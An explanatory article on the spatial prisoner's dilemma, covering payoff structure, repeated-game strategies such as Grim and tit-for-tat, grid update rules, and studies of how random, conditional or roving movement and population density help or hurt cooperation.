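# Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Grid: How Movement and Population Size Change the Outcome

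## The game, the grid and the ways of moving

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of computer simulations in which agents on a grid play a two-player game against their neighbours and change their behaviour according to how well it scores. Biologists, physicists, economists and political scientists use these models to study how cooperation can survive among agents who would each gain by cheating. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the underlying game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later named it. Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known grid version in 1992, with agents that never moved. Later models let agents wander or leave bad neighbours, with populations ranging from a few dozen to many thousands. Their results do not all agree, partly because of details of the set-up.

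### One round and many

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other will do. The payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. T must exceed R, R must exceed P, and P must exceed S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give the row player these payoffs:

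| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defection earns more than cooperation whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Most authors also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

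The same arithmetic applies in a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If half the agents cooperate, a cooperator averages 1.5 per meeting and a defector 3. The size of the gap depends on the proportion of cooperators, but defectors always earn more, so cooperation dies out if agents copy whoever earns more.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the chance that, after any round, the same two players meet for another, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). A player using the Grim strategy cooperates until the partner defects, then defects forever. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which calls this player a "Grudger", works out what a permanent defector earns against it. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Weighting each round by the chance that it happens gives a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), and multiplying by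 (1 − δ) gives an average of 5 − 4δ per round. A player who always cooperates with Grim averages 3, so defecting has no advantage when δ is at least 1/2. For example, the defector averages 4 at δ = 1/4 but only 2 at δ = 3/4.

In letters, Grim resists a permanent defector when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a single betrayal gains over cooperating, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from the round of betrayal to each punished round that follows. With the standard values the fraction is 2/4, but it changes with the payoffs. Much of the grid literature sets R = 1 and P = S = 0 and varies only T, a borderline case that Vainstein and Arenzon (2015), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, call the weak prisoner's dilemma. At T = 1.4, a common choice, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

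The condition assumes that neither player knows which round is the last. If both know, defection in the final round is certain, so the threat of punishment cannot deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The condition also does not cover how cooperation gets started. Against a permanent defector, Grim earns 0 once and then 1 a round, an average of δ. Two defectors get 1 from each other, so a lone Grim player in a population of defectors always scores slightly less than they do. In a well-mixed population at δ = 3/4, Grim players outscore the defectors only if they make up more than a fifth of the total. At δ = 0.9, about 6% is enough.

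### Two meanings of "repeated"

Grim works because players remember their opponents' past moves, but many grid models called "repeated" or "iterated" have no memory. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) point out in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* that an iterated game makes sense only if players can recall their opponents' earlier choices. Their agents play a one-shot game with each neighbour, update their strategies, and then play the same neighbours again with no record of what happened.

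Some work uses the language of repeated games more loosely. A code comment in *Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma on a Grid*, an example model in Mesa, an open-source Python library for agent-based simulation, calls the model "iterated", but each agent stores only its current move, its next move and a running score. In the theory of repeated games, "shadow of the future" means the prospect that others will reciprocate, but the phrase also appears in work on agents that cannot reciprocate.

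The one-half condition applies only to agents with memory. A memoryless agent always cooperates or always defects, whatever its partners did, until it copies another strategy. A defector living beside a memoryless cooperator therefore collects 5 every round, without retaliation, for as long as that neighbour remains a cooperator. If meeting the same neighbours again helps memoryless cooperators, it must be because cooperators who live next to one another score well and others copy them.

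Some models combine both kinds of repetition. In *Agents with Heterogeneous Strategies Interacting in a Spatial IPD* (Schweitzer, Mach and Mühlenbein, 2005), each agent plays its four neighbours several times within a generation and can remember each neighbour's last action.

### A strategy as four numbers

In most models with memory, agents remember only the last round. A memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round with that partner: both cooperated, only the agent cooperated, only the partner cooperated, or both defected. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) gives the standard examples in this notation.

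| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps its move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one. Grim defects forever after the partner's first defection, but it needs to remember only the previous round. It cooperates only after mutual cooperation, which cannot happen again once Grim has started defecting. The four numbers do not include the opening move, which has to be specified separately.

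The probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1. Values in between are a convenient way to express cooperative intent, meaning an agent's current disposition to cooperate as distinct from what it then does. An agent's intent is whichever of its four probabilities applies after its last meeting, and it cooperates with that probability. A memoryless agent's intent is either 1 or 0.

Agents that usually cooperate after mutual cooperation can still cooperate rarely over a long game. *Agent Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperative Communities*, a 1999 simulation study by Majeski, Linden and colleagues, mentions a "stingy" relative of Grim with the numbers (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). It cooperates with probability 0.85 after mutual cooperation and 0.05 after any other outcome. When two such agents meet, the chance that both cooperate again after mutual cooperation is about 0.72, so a spell of mutual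 cooperation lasts between three and four rounds on average. Once it breaks, the chance that both cooperate in any given round is one in 400. Over a very long game, each agent cooperates in fewer than 6% of rounds. Two agents with (0.99, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) cooperate about 73% of the time, mostly because mutual cooperation breaks down less often and recovers faster.

The calculation behind these figures works for any two memory-one players. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes their game as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, with the four outcomes of a round as its states. If all the players' probabilities of cooperating lie strictly between 0 and 1, the chain settles into the same long-run frequencies whatever the first moves were. A player's cooperation rate is the total frequency of the two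 outcomes in which that player cooperated.

### The grid and one round of play

The board is a square grid of cells, each holding at most one agent. Most models wrap the edges, so that a cell on the far right borders one on the far left. Without wrapping, agents at the edge have fewer partners. Each agent plays the occupants of its neighbourhood, which is either the four cells that share a side with its own (the von Neumann neighbourhood) or the eight that surround it (the Moore neighbourhood). Some models leave cells empty, which agents need in order to move. A few models, including the classic Nowak and May design as the textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents it, also have each agent play against itself. This slightly favours cooperators, who earn R from playing themselves while defectors earn P.

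Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon use a good baseline design in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* They scatter equal numbers of memoryless cooperators and defectors at random on a wrapped 100 by 100 grid, leaving some cells empty. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Each agent plays the game once with every occupied cell among its four neighbours, making the same move against all of them.
2. Each agent adds up its payoffs.
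3. Each agent compares its total with its neighbours' totals and takes on the strategy of the highest scorer, keeping its own if it did best. All agents switch simultaneously.
4. Each agent picks one of the four adjacent cells at random and, if that cell is empty, steps into it with probability m.

The third step is the update rule. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Schweitzer and colleagues calculate that a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours out of four averages 2.25 per game, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour averages 2. If these two agents are neighbours and none of the defector's other neighbours scores higher than the cooperator, the defector becomes a cooperator. With two cooperating neighbours, the defector would have averaged 3 and remained a defector.

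Models differ at nearly every step. Schweitzer and colleagues divide an agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, whereas Vainstein and colleagues use the sum. On a full grid the choice makes no difference. On a grid with gaps, the sum favours agents with more neighbours. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours totals 9 and one with a single cooperating neighbour totals 3, though both average 3. Mesa's agents compare scores accumulated since the start of the run.

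Models also differ in the timing of their steps. Vainstein and colleagues also run the steps in the order play, move, update, so that an agent carries its score to a new cell and compares it there with agents it may never have played. They find that changing the order changes the outcome qualitatively. Mesa lets the user choose whether agents act all at once, in a fixed sequence or in random order, and the model's outcome depends on that choice.

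Copying can also be probabilistic. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) studies both the copy-the-best rule and a rule in which agent A picks a random neighbour B and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^((f_A − f_B)/K)), where f_A and f_B are their scores and K is the amount of noise. Equal scores give a probability of one half. With K = 0.1, A copies a neighbour who is ahead by 0.4 about 98% of the time, and one who is behind by 0.4 about 2% of the time. Agents therefore sometimes copy a lower-scoring neighbour, which the copy-the-best rule never allows.

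In Majeski and colleagues' model, agents reproduce and die instead of copying strategies. Each agent has a memory-one strategy and a store of energy, which rises with payoffs and falls with a cost of living that grows as the grid fills up. An agent dies if its energy drops below zero. If its energy reaches 1,000 units, it splits into two agents with half the energy each, and in one birth out of five the four probabilities in the new agent's strategy shift slightly at random. The number of agents can therefore rise and fall, whereas under copying it stays fixed.

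### Staying, wandering and leaving

With no movement, an agent keeps its cell for the whole run. Under local random movement, it takes a random step to an adjacent empty cell, as in the fourth step of the baseline round. Its mobility, m, is the probability that it tries to move in a given round. Some models let agents jump to any empty cell on the grid, which takes them away from all their former neighbours at once. Under conditional movement, an agent moves in response to something that has happened to it, such as a poor payoff or a neighbour's defection.

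These categories overlap, because what triggers a move and how far it goes are separate choices. Majeski and colleagues compare "local" with "global" movement, but both are conditional in their model. An agent can move only if its total payoff for the round is zero or less, and its chance of moving grows with the size of its loss, reaching roughly 4% for a loss of 4 units. An agent with no neighbours earns nothing, so it can also move, whereas a rule that reacted only to a partner's defection would leave it in place. Even the runs "without movement" contain some mixing, because the program puts each new agent in a randomly chosen empty cell, possibly far from its parent.

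Mobility also differs from how often agents actually move. If agents fill 90% of the cells at random, a randomly chosen adjacent cell is empty one time in ten, so an agent with mobility 1 moves about once in ten rounds. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which varies mobility and crowding together, finds that agents on a nearly full grid mostly stay put even when they try to move. Each move can end one series of meetings and begin another, so movement directly affects the δ in the one-half condition.

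### Size, and what a run reports

"Population size" can refer to at least four quantities: population number (the count of agents), grid area (the count of cells), density (agents per cell) and the average number of neighbours (roughly density times four or eight, depending on the neighbourhood). Majeski and colleagues start with 60 agents on a 20 by 20 grid, a density of 0.15. Each agent has 0.6 neighbours on average, and about half of the agents begin with nobody to play. Vainstein and colleagues, at a density of 0.7 on a much larger grid, have 7,000 agents with an average of 2.8 neighbours each.

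Population size, density and the number of neighbours do not always change together. Doubling the agents on a fixed grid doubles density and the number of neighbours, but doubling the grid's area as well leaves both unchanged. Switching from four neighbours to eight doubles the number of partners without adding agents. A claim that cooperation falls "in larger populations" could rest on any of these changes, and they may affect cooperation differently.

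The main output of a run is the share of cooperators, usually measured once it has stopped drifting. For memoryless agents, this is the fraction of agents who currently cooperate. For agents with probabilistic strategies, it is the fraction of moves that are cooperative. Vainstein and colleagues also count the agents who changed strategy in the latest round, because the overall share can hold steady while individual agents keep switching back and forth, as happens in some of their runs.

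Majeski and colleagues sort their runs into three classes by how cooperation changes over time. In the first, the cooperation rate rises above 95% and stays there to the end. In the second, it quickly falls below 5% and stays there. In the third, long cooperative periods alternate with crashes to near-universal defection. In a memoryless model where strategies change only by copying, full cooperation is permanent because no defector is left to copy. Where mutation keeps introducing new strategies, as in Majeski and colleagues' model, even a fully cooperative population can later collapse.

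The number of runs matters because starting positions are random. Vainstein and Arenzon average over 100 starting arrangements. An average of 50% cooperators could mean that cooperators and defectors coexist in every run, or that half the runs end in full cooperation and the other half in none. Counting how often runs end in each state shows which is the case.

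## The case that movement undermines cooperation

Early models in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma could change partners consistently suggested that movement limits cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Ferrière and Michod, 1996) reviews that work before arguing against part of it. Movement can separate two partners before one is punished for betraying the other, break up the clusters that memoryless cooperators need to survive, and carry defectors to new victims.

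### Partners who drift apart

Grim deters a permanent defector only if the same two players are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that after each round either partner may leave, each with probability m and independently of the other, and that they never meet again once one has gone. The pair then lasts another round only if both stay, which happens with probability (1 − m)². With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the one-half condition becomes

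(1 − m)² ≥ 1/2, so m ≤ 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29.

A defector facing Grim partners averages 5 − 4δ per round, and a cooperator averages 3. With δ = (1 − m)², the defector's average rises quickly with m:

| Chance that each partner leaves (m) | Chance that the pair lasts another round | Defector's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

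The limit of 0.29 on m depends on the payoffs. At T = 1.4, R = 1 and P = S = 0, it is about 0.47. The limit falls if relationships also end for other reasons. With the standard payoffs and a 10% chance each round that the game stops, it is about 0.25. If only one of the two partners ever moves, the limit rises from 0.29 to 0.5.

The calculation stops when a pair separates, but its result also holds if agents on a grid go on to play new partners who know nothing about their past. A permanent defector who gets a new Grim partner after each separation earns 5 in the first round with each partner and 1 in every later round. A fraction 1 − δ of its rounds are first rounds, so it still averages 5 − 4δ.

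The assumption that former partners never meet again matters because it often fails on a grid. An agent that steps aside is still close to its old partner, and the cell it has just left is empty. On a crowded grid, stepping back may be its only available move. Vainstein and colleagues note that movement makes a future meeting less likely for near neighbours and more likely for distant ones. With the eight-cell neighbourhood, a single step may leave the two agents as neighbours. An agent standing beside its partner can step in three directions, and two of them leave the pair touching diagonally.

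The 0.29 limit applies to how often agents actually leave, which on a crowded grid is far below their mobility. Two neighbours on a 90% full grid can each move in at most about one round in ten, so they stay together for another round with a probability of at least 0.81, well above one half. Ferrière and Michod derive the chance of a repeat meeting from the players' mobility, their death rate, the time between rounds and the population density, rather than fixing it in advance. In their model, reciprocators that diffuse across space can benefit from some movement.

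None of this applies to memoryless agents, which never retaliate. If movement harms them, it must do so by changing who their neighbours are.

### Clusters that need to hold still

Nowak and May's 1992 model is the standard demonstration that staying put can be enough to sustain cooperation. They filled every cell of a 200 by 200 grid with memoryless cooperators and defectors. Each agent played its eight neighbours and itself, then copied the highest scorer among them. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that with R = 1, T = 1.85 and P = S = 0, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8% for most starting arrangements. Clusters of both types keep growing, colliding and breaking up. In a well-mixed population, the same agents would all end up defecting. Nisioti's blog post *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, which reproduces the 1992 results, shows clusters of cooperators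 at T = 1.77 and constantly changing fractal patterns at T = 1.9.

A smaller case, with four neighbours and T = 1.4, can be worked by hand. A two-by-two block of cooperators starts out surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. Eight defectors border the block, and each touches one cooperator and earns 1.4. All eight see a cooperator earning more than any defector nearby and copy it, so the block grows from 4 cooperators to 12, then to 20 and 32. A lone cooperator earns nothing, and two side by side earn 1 each. Both are less than the 1.4 earned by the defectors around them, so these cooperators switch to defection at the next update.

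In the reverse case, a single defector among cooperators earns 1.4 from each of its four neighbours, a total of 5.6. Those neighbours earn 3 each, and the cooperators next to them earn at most 4, so all four copy the defector. The original defector, now surrounded by defectors, earns nothing, but each of the four new defectors still has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.2, which is more than any cooperator can earn. The number of defectors therefore grows from 1 to 5, then to 13 and 25. With a slightly smaller temptation, T = 1.3, the four new defectors would earn only 3.9, the cooperators next to them would copy better-off cooperators behind them, and the number of defectors would stay at five.

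At T = 1.4, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other, depending on the shape of the border between them. Along a straight edge, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 1.4, so the cooperators advance. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8 and loses to a cooperator with three. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2 and always wins. Schweitzer and colleagues worked through all such comparisons and mapped which payoffs lead to which long-run pattern. These payoffs, scaled up, fall in the region where cooperators survive as a shifting minority. In one of their runs from that region, a single cluster of nine cooperators grew, split into smaller clusters, and grew and split again.

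A single swap can also make a small cluster shrink instead of grow. If one cooperator in the two-by-two block trades places with a neighbouring defector just before a round, that defector then has three cooperating neighbours, the one that moved and two from the block. It earns 4.2, while the best-placed cooperator earns 2. After everyone has copied, three cooperators remain, whereas the undisturbed block would have grown to twelve. By symmetry, the result is the same whichever cooperator moves and whichever defecting neighbour it trades with.

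Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013), in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*, tested whether movement undermines cooperation. They filled a 100 by 100 grid with memoryless cooperators and defectors. Cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by c and raises its partner's by 1. Individuals play random neighbours about five times per lifetime, and their fitness depends on their average payoff so far. Neighbours of the opposite type replace them at a rate that rises with those neighbours' fitness. Separately, each individual swaps places with a random neighbour an average of M times per lifetime.

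With no swapping, cooperators took over the grid when c was below about 0.163, and defectors took over when it was higher. Lasting mixtures never appeared. As M rose, swapping blurred the edges of the clusters, cooperators had fewer cooperating neighbors, and the threshold for c fell sharply. A couple of swaps per lifetime was enough to put cooperation at risk. Gelimson and colleagues conclude that the spatial prisoner's dilemma can explain cooperation only where individuals move no faster than they reproduce, and they doubt that most natural populations meet that condition.

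They go further in their abstract, claiming that even small mobility strongly restricts cooperation, but their measurements support this less well. At M = 0.5, the critical cost on the grid was still about 0.161, almost the same as with no movement. On a one-dimensional line, it rose slightly, from 0.347 to 0.362. Movement harmed cooperation at higher rates, on the order of one swap per lifetime and above.

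Movement can also undermine cooperation off the grid. *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* (2009) models agents that move continuously across a plane. With a temptation of 1.1, every run at low speed ended in full cooperation. The chance of full cooperation fell to zero near a speed of 0.05 in the model's units, and above about 0.1 cooperation never survived. Movement at any speed also ended the coexistence of the two strategies, because it spread the winning strategy to everyone. At low speeds and low temptation the winning strategy was cooperation, so the loss of coexistence is weaker evidence that movement undermines cooperation than the collapse at high speed.

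### Stirring until everyone is a stranger

Theorists often push the argument to its limit. If agents move fast enough, position stops mattering and the grid becomes a well-mixed population. Gelimson and colleagues derive what follows. Let x be the share of cooperators. With a baseline fitness of 1, a benefit of 1 and a cost c, the two types have expected fitness

cooperator: 1 + x − c  
defector: 1 + x.

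Defectors are ahead by c whatever the value of x, and the share of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

When both types are present, the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−c) each lifetime, so the cooperators' share keeps falling. If the population starts half and half and the cost is c = 0.1, cooperators make up 27% of it after ten lifetimes and less than 1% after fifty. On the motionless grid, the population reaches full cooperation at the same cost.

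Movement can also separate successful cooperators from the players who copied them. *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) models a population in which some players have more influence over others' strategies. An influential cooperator does well partly because its neighbours have copied it and now cooperate with it. Moving quickly leaves these followers behind, and the paper treats such motion as mixing that favours defection. In every case plotted, cooperation disappeared once mobility passed some threshold, although moderate mobility below that threshold could increase it.

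Fast movement does not necessarily make a population well mixed. *Fast flowing populations are not well mixed* (2017) reports that, in populations stirred by a moving fluid, whether the standard theory predicts a strategy's chances of success depends mainly on how far each individual's interactions reach and on the rule by which types replace one another, and much less on the speed and manner of the stirring. This carries over to the grid, where each agent still plays at most four or eight others in a round and copies one of the same few, however fast agents move. The well-mixed equations instead assume that each agent's payoff reflects the whole population.

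Gelimson and colleagues recover those equations at high mobility. They attribute this to individuals in their model collecting payoffs throughout their lives, so that a fast mover's fitness averages over partners from all over the grid. In many other grid models, agents copy strategies after a single round, so the high-mobility limit needs to be checked for each update rule.

### Defectors that move on

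Dugatkin and Wilson (1991) and Enquist and Leimar (1993) modeled what happens when only defectors move. In both models, as Ferrière and Michod describe them, cooperators stay in place and play tit-for-tat, while a defector takes the temptation payoff, leaves before its victim can retaliate, and does the same to the next one. Reciprocators can resist defectors who stay, but these mobile defectors can invade them. Dugatkin and Wilson called this kind of defector a "rover", and Enquist and Leimar called it a "free-rider".

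Everything then depends on how quickly a rover finds its next victim. Suppose it spends s rounds searching after each betrayal, earning nothing, and each move costs it k. It earns T − k in every 1 + s rounds, while two cooperators who stay together earn R each round. Roving pays when

k + sR < T − R.

The left-hand side is the cost of moving plus the mutual-cooperation payoff the rover gives up while searching, and the right-hand side is the gain from one betrayal. With the standard payoffs, the inequality becomes k + 3s < 2. Even if moving is free, roving is worse than cooperating when each search takes one round, because the rover earns 5 every two rounds and a settled cooperator earns 6. With R = 1 and T = 1.4, searches must take less than 0.4 of a round on average for roving to be better.

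The inequality also assumes that every stranger is a reciprocator, which becomes less true as rovers spread. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so rovers are overrepresented among agents looking for a partner. If a fraction q of these agents are reciprocators, a rover with no search time averages 1 + 4q, which exceeds a settled cooperator's 3 only when q is above one half.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, study the setting most favorable to the rover. Agents can leave after any round and get a new partner before the next, and new partners know nothing about each other's past. No population in which everyone cooperates from the first round is stable here, because a mutant that defects and leaves every round earns T each time, while the residents average at most R.

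Players can protect themselves from partners who exploit them and leave by defecting at the start of every relationship and cooperating only if the partner stays. One round of defection may not be enough. With the standard payoffs and a 90% chance each round that a pair continues if neither partner chooses to leave, residents who defect once and then cooperate average 2.8. A mutant that defects in the first round, defects again when its partner starts cooperating, and then leaves averages about 2.9, so it can still invade. If residents defect for two rounds first, they average 2.62, and a mutant that waits until the third round to exploit them gets only about 2.2. Cooperation can therefore survive free and instant departure, though every relationship begins with defection. Across the range of payoffs and continuation probabilities that Graser and colleagues simulated, the option to leave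 raised average cooperation by 42%, partly because agents used it to get away from defectors.

The early rover models have no grid. Partners meet at random, and Vainstein and colleagues point out that these models treat mobility as a penalty for wandering between patches that have no spatial arrangement. Gibbons and colleagues (2016) make a related criticism of Enquist and Leimar, who consider how individuals move but not how a cluster of cooperators can come to resist free-riders as a group.

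A grid makes roving harder, because the rover has to walk to its next victim and needs an empty cell to walk into. Suppose 70% of cells are full and a rover stands next to a reciprocator it has just betrayed. If it tries one of the four directions at random each round, it gets away in about 22% of rounds. In the others it stays where it is, and the reciprocator punishes it. Even if every move brought it to new reciprocators, it would average only 1.9 per neighbour per round, against 3 for a settled cooperator. It could earn more than the cooperator only when less than a third of the grid is full, and at that density about 30% of its moves or more would leave it with no neighbour to exploit. A rover that can see where the gaps are has an exit about two-thirds of the time at 70% density, and it averages 3.6 on the same assumption. The threat to cooperation on a grid therefore comes from defectors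 that can choose where to go and have enough empty cells to move into.

Mobile defectors do not always destroy cooperation. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let mobility evolve alongside cooperation on a lattice. They expected that movement could help cooperators escape and regroup or help defectors catch them. In their simulations, defectors continually chased cooperators, but natural selection still maintained cooperation.

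On a grid, the firmer evidence against movement concerns random movement among memoryless agents. When Vainstein and colleagues' agents play, copy and then move, populations whose agents try to move every round end up with fewer cooperators than populations whose agents never move, at every density. In sparse populations, any movement eliminates cooperation because defectors wander into small, isolated clusters of cooperators that would have survived if everyone had stayed still. But in more crowded populations, agents that move only occasionally cooperate more than agents that never move.

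## The case that a little random movement helps

Vainstein and colleagues reported in 2007 that rare movement can help memoryless cooperators, and later studies looked for the same effect with other payoffs and on an open plane. The benefit depends on how often agents move, how crowded the grid is, and whether agents move before or after they copy one another.

### Empty cells and frozen borders

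Empty cells can raise cooperation even when nobody moves. *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games*, an earlier study by Vainstein and Arenzon, used the same 100 by 100 grid, four neighbours and copy-the-best rule, but left some cells permanently empty. At T = 1.4, the cooperators' share peaked at roughly 54% at a density of about 0.95, almost 40% higher than on a full grid. Above that density, every agent in the main connected group eventually changed strategy, while below it some never did, because the gaps stopped the borders between cooperators and defectors from moving.

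The border between cooperators and defectors can freeze in a corridor one cell wide with empty cells along both sides. If cooperators fill the left half and defectors the right, the last cooperator earns 1 from the cooperator behind it, which earns 2. The first defector earns 1.4. The last cooperator copies its higher-earning neighbour, the cooperator behind it, and so keeps cooperating. The first defector earned more than either neighbour, so it keeps defecting. Neither side advances, whereas cooperators would advance along a straight border on a full grid.

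When players don't move, the fixed borders of cooperative clusters protect them from invasion but also keep them from growing. At a density of 0.7, a motionless population that starts half cooperative ends with only about 20% cooperators. The loss comes early, when defectors convert cooperators who started alone or in small groups. Empty cells then prevent the surviving clusters from recovering much of the loss.

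Rare movement can restart the advance. Suppose a cooperator from elsewhere moves into the empty cell beside the last cooperator in the corridor. The last cooperator now earns 2, and the first defector copies it. If a defector moves into that cell instead, it earns 1.4, but the last cooperator still has a neighbour earning 2 and does not switch. So a chance arrival in this cell either helps the cooperators or changes nothing. Arrivals elsewhere can hurt them. A defector that moves into a cell with three cooperators around it earns 4.2, and all three switch to defection.

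### Copying first, then moving

Vainstein and colleagues first ran the baseline round described earlier, in which agents copy before they move. They set T = 1.4 and averaged each result over 30 to 130 runs.

At a density of 0.7, cooperators recover from their early losses and then coexist with defectors as long as mobility is below about 0.33. Above that they die out, though sometimes very slowly. Because only three cells in ten are empty, an agent with a mobility of 0.33 moves in about one round in ten.

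Below the threshold, the share of cooperators rises as mobility falls towards zero, but drops abruptly to 20% when mobility is exactly zero. The frozen borders probably explain the drop. They stay blocked forever if nobody moves, but even very rare movement eventually unblocks them, and the simulations run long enough for that to happen.

With mobility fixed at 0.1, the cooperators' share peaks at a density of about 0.75, and it is higher than in a motionless population over a broad range of densities. At a density of 0.9, movement lowers the share below the motionless population's 52%. Gaps slow defectors down, and a nearly full grid has few gaps.

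Vainstein and colleagues therefore found that, under this order of events, movement helped cooperation only when it was rare and the density was intermediate, and cooperators never took over completely. The benefit also seems to depend on copying. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, where agents learn from their own payoffs, low mobility produces the least cooperation when agents know nothing about their neighbours.

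### Moving first, then copying

In the other version, agents move before they copy, so an agent's new neighbours decide whether to copy it based on the score it earned in its old cell.

Suppose a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours has earned 3, then moves out of its cluster and lands beside three defectors. If copying comes after moving, each defector copies it and becomes a cooperator, unless that defector or another one beside it has earned more than 3. If copying comes before moving, the cooperator must play its next round in the new place before anyone copies again. It earns nothing there, while each defector earns at least 1.4 from exploiting it, so it becomes a defector.

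Defectors carry their scores too, so a defector that has exploited three cooperators arrives with 4.2. But those cooperators no longer have it as a neighbour when they copy, so they may go on cooperating. High scores come from having cooperators nearby, so a high-scoring agent that moves will usually find fewer cooperators around it. Since agents can convert only neighbours of the other type, this tends to hurt high-scoring defectors and help high-scoring cooperators.

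Cooperators with low scores also gain from leaving. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, point out that a cooperator beside a defector will usually switch to defecting if it stays, but may end up alone and keep cooperating if it moves away. If nobody else moves, a cooperator that takes one step has about a 44% chance of landing with no neighbours at a density of 0.24, and under a 3% chance at a density of 0.7.

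The long-run results for agents that move at all differ accordingly:

| | Copy, then move | Move, then copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse grid | Defectors take over | Defectors take over |
| Middling density | Both coexist if mobility is low; defectors take over if it is high | Cooperators take over |
| Nearly full grid | Both coexist | Both coexist |

As density changes, the population switches sharply from defectors to cooperators. At a density of 0.24, near this switch, raising mobility turns universal defection into universal cooperation. Higher mobility also widens the range of densities at which cooperators take over. But at a density of 0.8, where the two strategies coexist, more movement means fewer cooperators. Cooperators do better when players move before copying than when no one moves, except at the lowest densities and those very close to full.

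Random movement can even help cooperation spread when cooperators are very rare. Vainstein and colleagues placed two cooperators in a population of defectors and found that the pair could convert everyone. The chance of this grew with mobility, except on grids too crowded for movement, and was close to zero without movement.

Two neighbouring cooperators can be enough to start a cluster. They earn 1 each from one another, while a defector touching either of them earns 1.4 and every other defector earns 0. If one of the cooperators moves away from the defectors exploiting it and lands among agents that earned 0, they copy it, and it may then have up to three cooperating neighbours in the next round. This depends on agents moving before they copy, because otherwise any defector beside the original pair would convert the cooperator it touched before that cooperator could move.

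Neither order is obviously right. Letting agents carry their scores when they move suits organisms whose past success travels with them, as stored energy does. Copying before moving suits agents that imitate whoever is doing well around them. If agents move and copy at unrelated times, only some moves will fall between playing and copying. Vainstein and Arenzon observe that the order matters most when agents move and copy at similar rates, and that researchers often neglect it. A strong benefit from random movement is hard to interpret without knowing the model's order of events.

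### When cooperating with a defector costs something

All of these results use P = S = 0, so a cooperator does no worse next to a defector than next to an empty cell. Sicardi and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains when S is negative, as a strict prisoner's dilemma with P = 0 requires. They kept T = 1.4 and R = 1, used grids from 100 by 100 to 500 by 500 cells, and averaged over at least 100 runs.

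When agents copy before moving, lowering S from 0 to −0.1 leaves the results identical, and they don't change until S reaches −0.2. Agents copy the highest scorer, so only the ranking of scores matters, and small changes in S don't alter it. Below −0.2, any movement eliminates cooperation at every density.

The threshold comes from a single comparison. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3R + S. A defector with two neighbours of each kind earns 2T + 2P. The cooperator is ahead when

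S > 2T + 2P − 3R = 2.8 − 3 = −0.2.

The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail this test, because the cooperator earns 9 and the defector 12. So under this order, movement helps only in fairly mild dilemmas, where the temptation to defect is small and a cooperator loses little by being exploited.

When agents move before copying, losses from being exploited matter much less. Sicardi and colleagues still found universal or nearly universal cooperation at a density of 0.5 with S as low as −2.5, and they calculate that lowering S below −3 causes no further change. Cooperators still spread because the ones that others copy have just left a cooperative neighbourhood and have not suffered those losses.

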